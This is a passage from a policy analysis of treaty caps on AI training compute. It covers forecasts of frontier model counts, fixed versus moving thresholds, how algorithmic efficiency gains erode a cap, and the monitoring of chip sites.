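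The rest of the gap probably comes from how developers use their chips, since the hardware arrived roughly as expected. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at typical efficiency. The record would now be about that size if the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's run, at about an eighth of that size, as the largest it knew of. Transformer links the change in how developers use chips to GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025.

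The second step of Kumar and Manning's forecast is the easiest to correct. It assumes that 40% of compute goes to released models, but OpenAI's share in 2024 was about 7%. Cutting the share to 10% makes every run in the forecast a quarter of the size. Because total compute grows about fourfold a year, this delays the forecast by roughly a year, and the median for the end of 2026 drops from 24 models above 10^26 FLOP to about 7. A treaty drafter could reasonably plan around the corrected figure and treat 24 as a high case.

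The delay could end quickly, since the chips for larger runs already exist. A drafter who relies on the low count should therefore keep checking what share of its chips each developer uses for a single run.

### A line that moves with the largest run

A regulator can keep the list short by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that, in each three-month period, rules could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model that existed when the period began. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with most of their simulations giving between 6 and 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third would cover 6 to 8 a year.

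The number stays steady because of the way the compute divides up. In Kumar and Manning's scheme, the top band always gets about 90% of the year's training compute, and its typical model is always about a third the size of the largest. The number of models in the band then depends only on the largest run's share:

models within a factor of ten ≈ 2.8 ÷ largest run's share of the year's training compute

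A share of 20% gives 14 models, whether the largest run is 10^25 or 10^28 FLOP. The actual count has varied more, with seven such models in 2020 and 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. The count above a fixed threshold has risen sharply. Rahman and colleagues counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone.

A steady count suits reporting duties because an agency that reviews safety tests can hire for about 15 models a year, and small developers drop off its list as the frontier advances. Epoch AI similarly defines a "frontier model" as one in the top ten by training compute at release.

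A ban can't be tied to the largest run in the same way. Suppose a treaty forbade any run above a tenth of the largest run ever. With Grok 4 as the reference, the cap would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody could legally use more compute than Grok 4 did, so the cap would never move. If the reference were the largest run of the previous year, the cap would fall tenfold every year, to 5 × 10^24 and then 5 × 10^23, regardless of what models trained under those caps could do.

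Negotiators could instead allow runs up to, say, twice the largest so far. That would limit the size of each increase, but each developer that used its full allowance would raise the limit for everyone else. Developers would also have a reason to overstate their largest runs, because doing so would make room for bigger ones.

A threshold that moves with the frontier also fails to account for absolute danger, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP does not become safer when another company trains one with 10^27. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier. A training ban assumes that risk comes from absolute compute.

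### Better methods shrink the run that a capability needs

A cap meant to keep models below a certain level of capability has to fall as methods improve. Researchers measure this progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. If that compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to chips, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

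The rate matters enormously for a treaty, and estimates of it vary widely. The last column shows how long a cap of 10^25 would take to reach 10^23 if it fell at that rate:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Years from 10^25 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's range of existing estimates, 2025 | 1.8 to 5.3 times | 7.8 to 2.8 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 6.6 to 2.6 |
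| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2.0 (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20 times (2 to 200) | 1.5 (6.6 to 0.9) |

The usual way to estimate how fast training methods improve is to pick a level of capability, find later models that reached it with less compute, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. Few models have both a known compute total and comparable test scores, so the result depends on a handful of data points. The newsletter mentions one estimate of 30,000-fold a year, which nobody takes seriously. Its author thinks the true rate is probably around tenfold a year but stresses that this is a loose guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget and got values from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, a sixteenfold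 spread.

*The Price of Progress* instead derived its threefold figure from how fast the price of running models with a given benchmark score fell. It used only data on openly available models and removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. The figure therefore measures efficiency in running models, which may not improve at the same pace as efficiency in training them.

The higher estimates may be closer to the progress a cap has to account for. MIRI's figure covers catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to match a capability already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The newsletter cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves today's large models in use, so developers under the cap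 could keep distilling them unless the limits on research also stopped that.

This example uses the threefold rate and a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP. It starts with the lower of the two illustrative site counts given earlier and assumes that the world's chips do not change.

| Years after the start | Cap | H100e for a 90-day run | Registration threshold, two-year margin | Sites able to break the cap |
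|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 160 H100e | 750 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 430 | 53 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 140 | 18 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 48 | 6 | 7,500 |
| 4.2 | 10^23 | 13 | 1.6 | 19,000 |

At the tenfold rate, it takes two years to reach the last row. Thirteen H100e is about five of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and inspectors can't find a cluster that small from its buildings or power use.

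Growth in the number of chips makes this worse. If capacity also rose 2.5 times a year, the number of sites in the table would roughly quadruple each year, to about 12,600 after two years. The cost of a given capability would also fall faster than the cap. Threefold better methods and 1.5 times more computing per dollar would together divide that cost by about 4.5 each year, so matching the capability of a $7.6 million run would cost about $380,000 two years later.

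A high starting cap would delay the need to monitor small clusters. A cap of 10^27 FLOP that fell threefold a year would take 4.2 years to reach 10^25, and inspectors would spend most of that period watching clusters of several thousand H100e or more. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a single H100 could do in 90 days what now takes 10^25 FLOP after about six and a half years, or after about three years if it improved tenfold a year, though the resulting model might not be dangerous.

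The rate also determines how often a treaty body has to revise the cap. By the yearly review in Miotti's draft, a run at the cap could achieve three times as much at the threefold rate, or ten times as much at the tenfold one. To keep that gain below a factor of two, the parties would have to revise the cap every seven or eight months at the threefold rate, or every three or four months at the tenfold one. International bodies seldom agree that quickly, so drafters might prefer to write a schedule of automatic cuts into the treaty and let the parties vote to suspend them.

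### What a cap in force would do to the trend

The growth rates and forecasts assume no cap. Epoch AI says its model leaves out any effect of regulation on the number of AI models, and Kumar and Manning note that rules could discourage companies from releasing models that fall under them. A ban would change the trend even before it took effect by giving developers a reason to finish large runs early. *The Closing Window* adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to hide some of their computing power.

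The ban would remove some demand for chips, but probably less than its supporters or opponents expect. If the five largest developers all divided their compute about equally between research and inference, as OpenAI did, their research and training took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. A ban could free at most that share at once, and would free less because small experiments would stay legal. People would also go on using existing models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than computing power itself.

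Investors might react more strongly than that share suggests, because many are paying for the models they expect in a few years. A sharp fall in chip orders would slow the growth in sites, but it would also leave idle chips on the rental market, and lower rents would put a banned run within reach of more firms. Installed chips would stay in place, so weak demand could stop the number of sites from growing but would not reduce it for years.

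A cap could slow the improvement of methods if that improvement depends on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get larger, one of them the switch to the transformer. In its experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of what looks like steady progress in methods comes from larger runs, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would slow it. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

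According to the newsletter, models improved over the past year even though training compute hardly grew, which better training data explains more easily than this view does. A cap on FLOP wouldn't stop a company from improving its data. It would also leave efficiency as the main legal way to build a better model, so companies might put more people to work on it.

Scher and colleagues' draft therefore limits research as well as training. *The Closing Window* argues that any pause longer than a few months would need some limit on research. It suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly. If limits on research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5 times, a cap would take over eleven years to fall from 10^25 to 10^23, instead of about four. Interviews would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves, and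 Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models already do a growing part of it.

If production controls let factories ship chips only to monitored data centres, new chips would enlarge sites that inspectors already watch, and the number of sites would no longer rise with the number of chips. The site count could still rise under a falling cap, because each cut would bring smaller existing clusters above the registration threshold. *The Closing Window* rates a loss of control over new or existing chips as difficult to reverse and progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. A government that waits two years before agreeing to a cap might still find most of the chips, but it would have to set the cap for whatever methods developers had by then.
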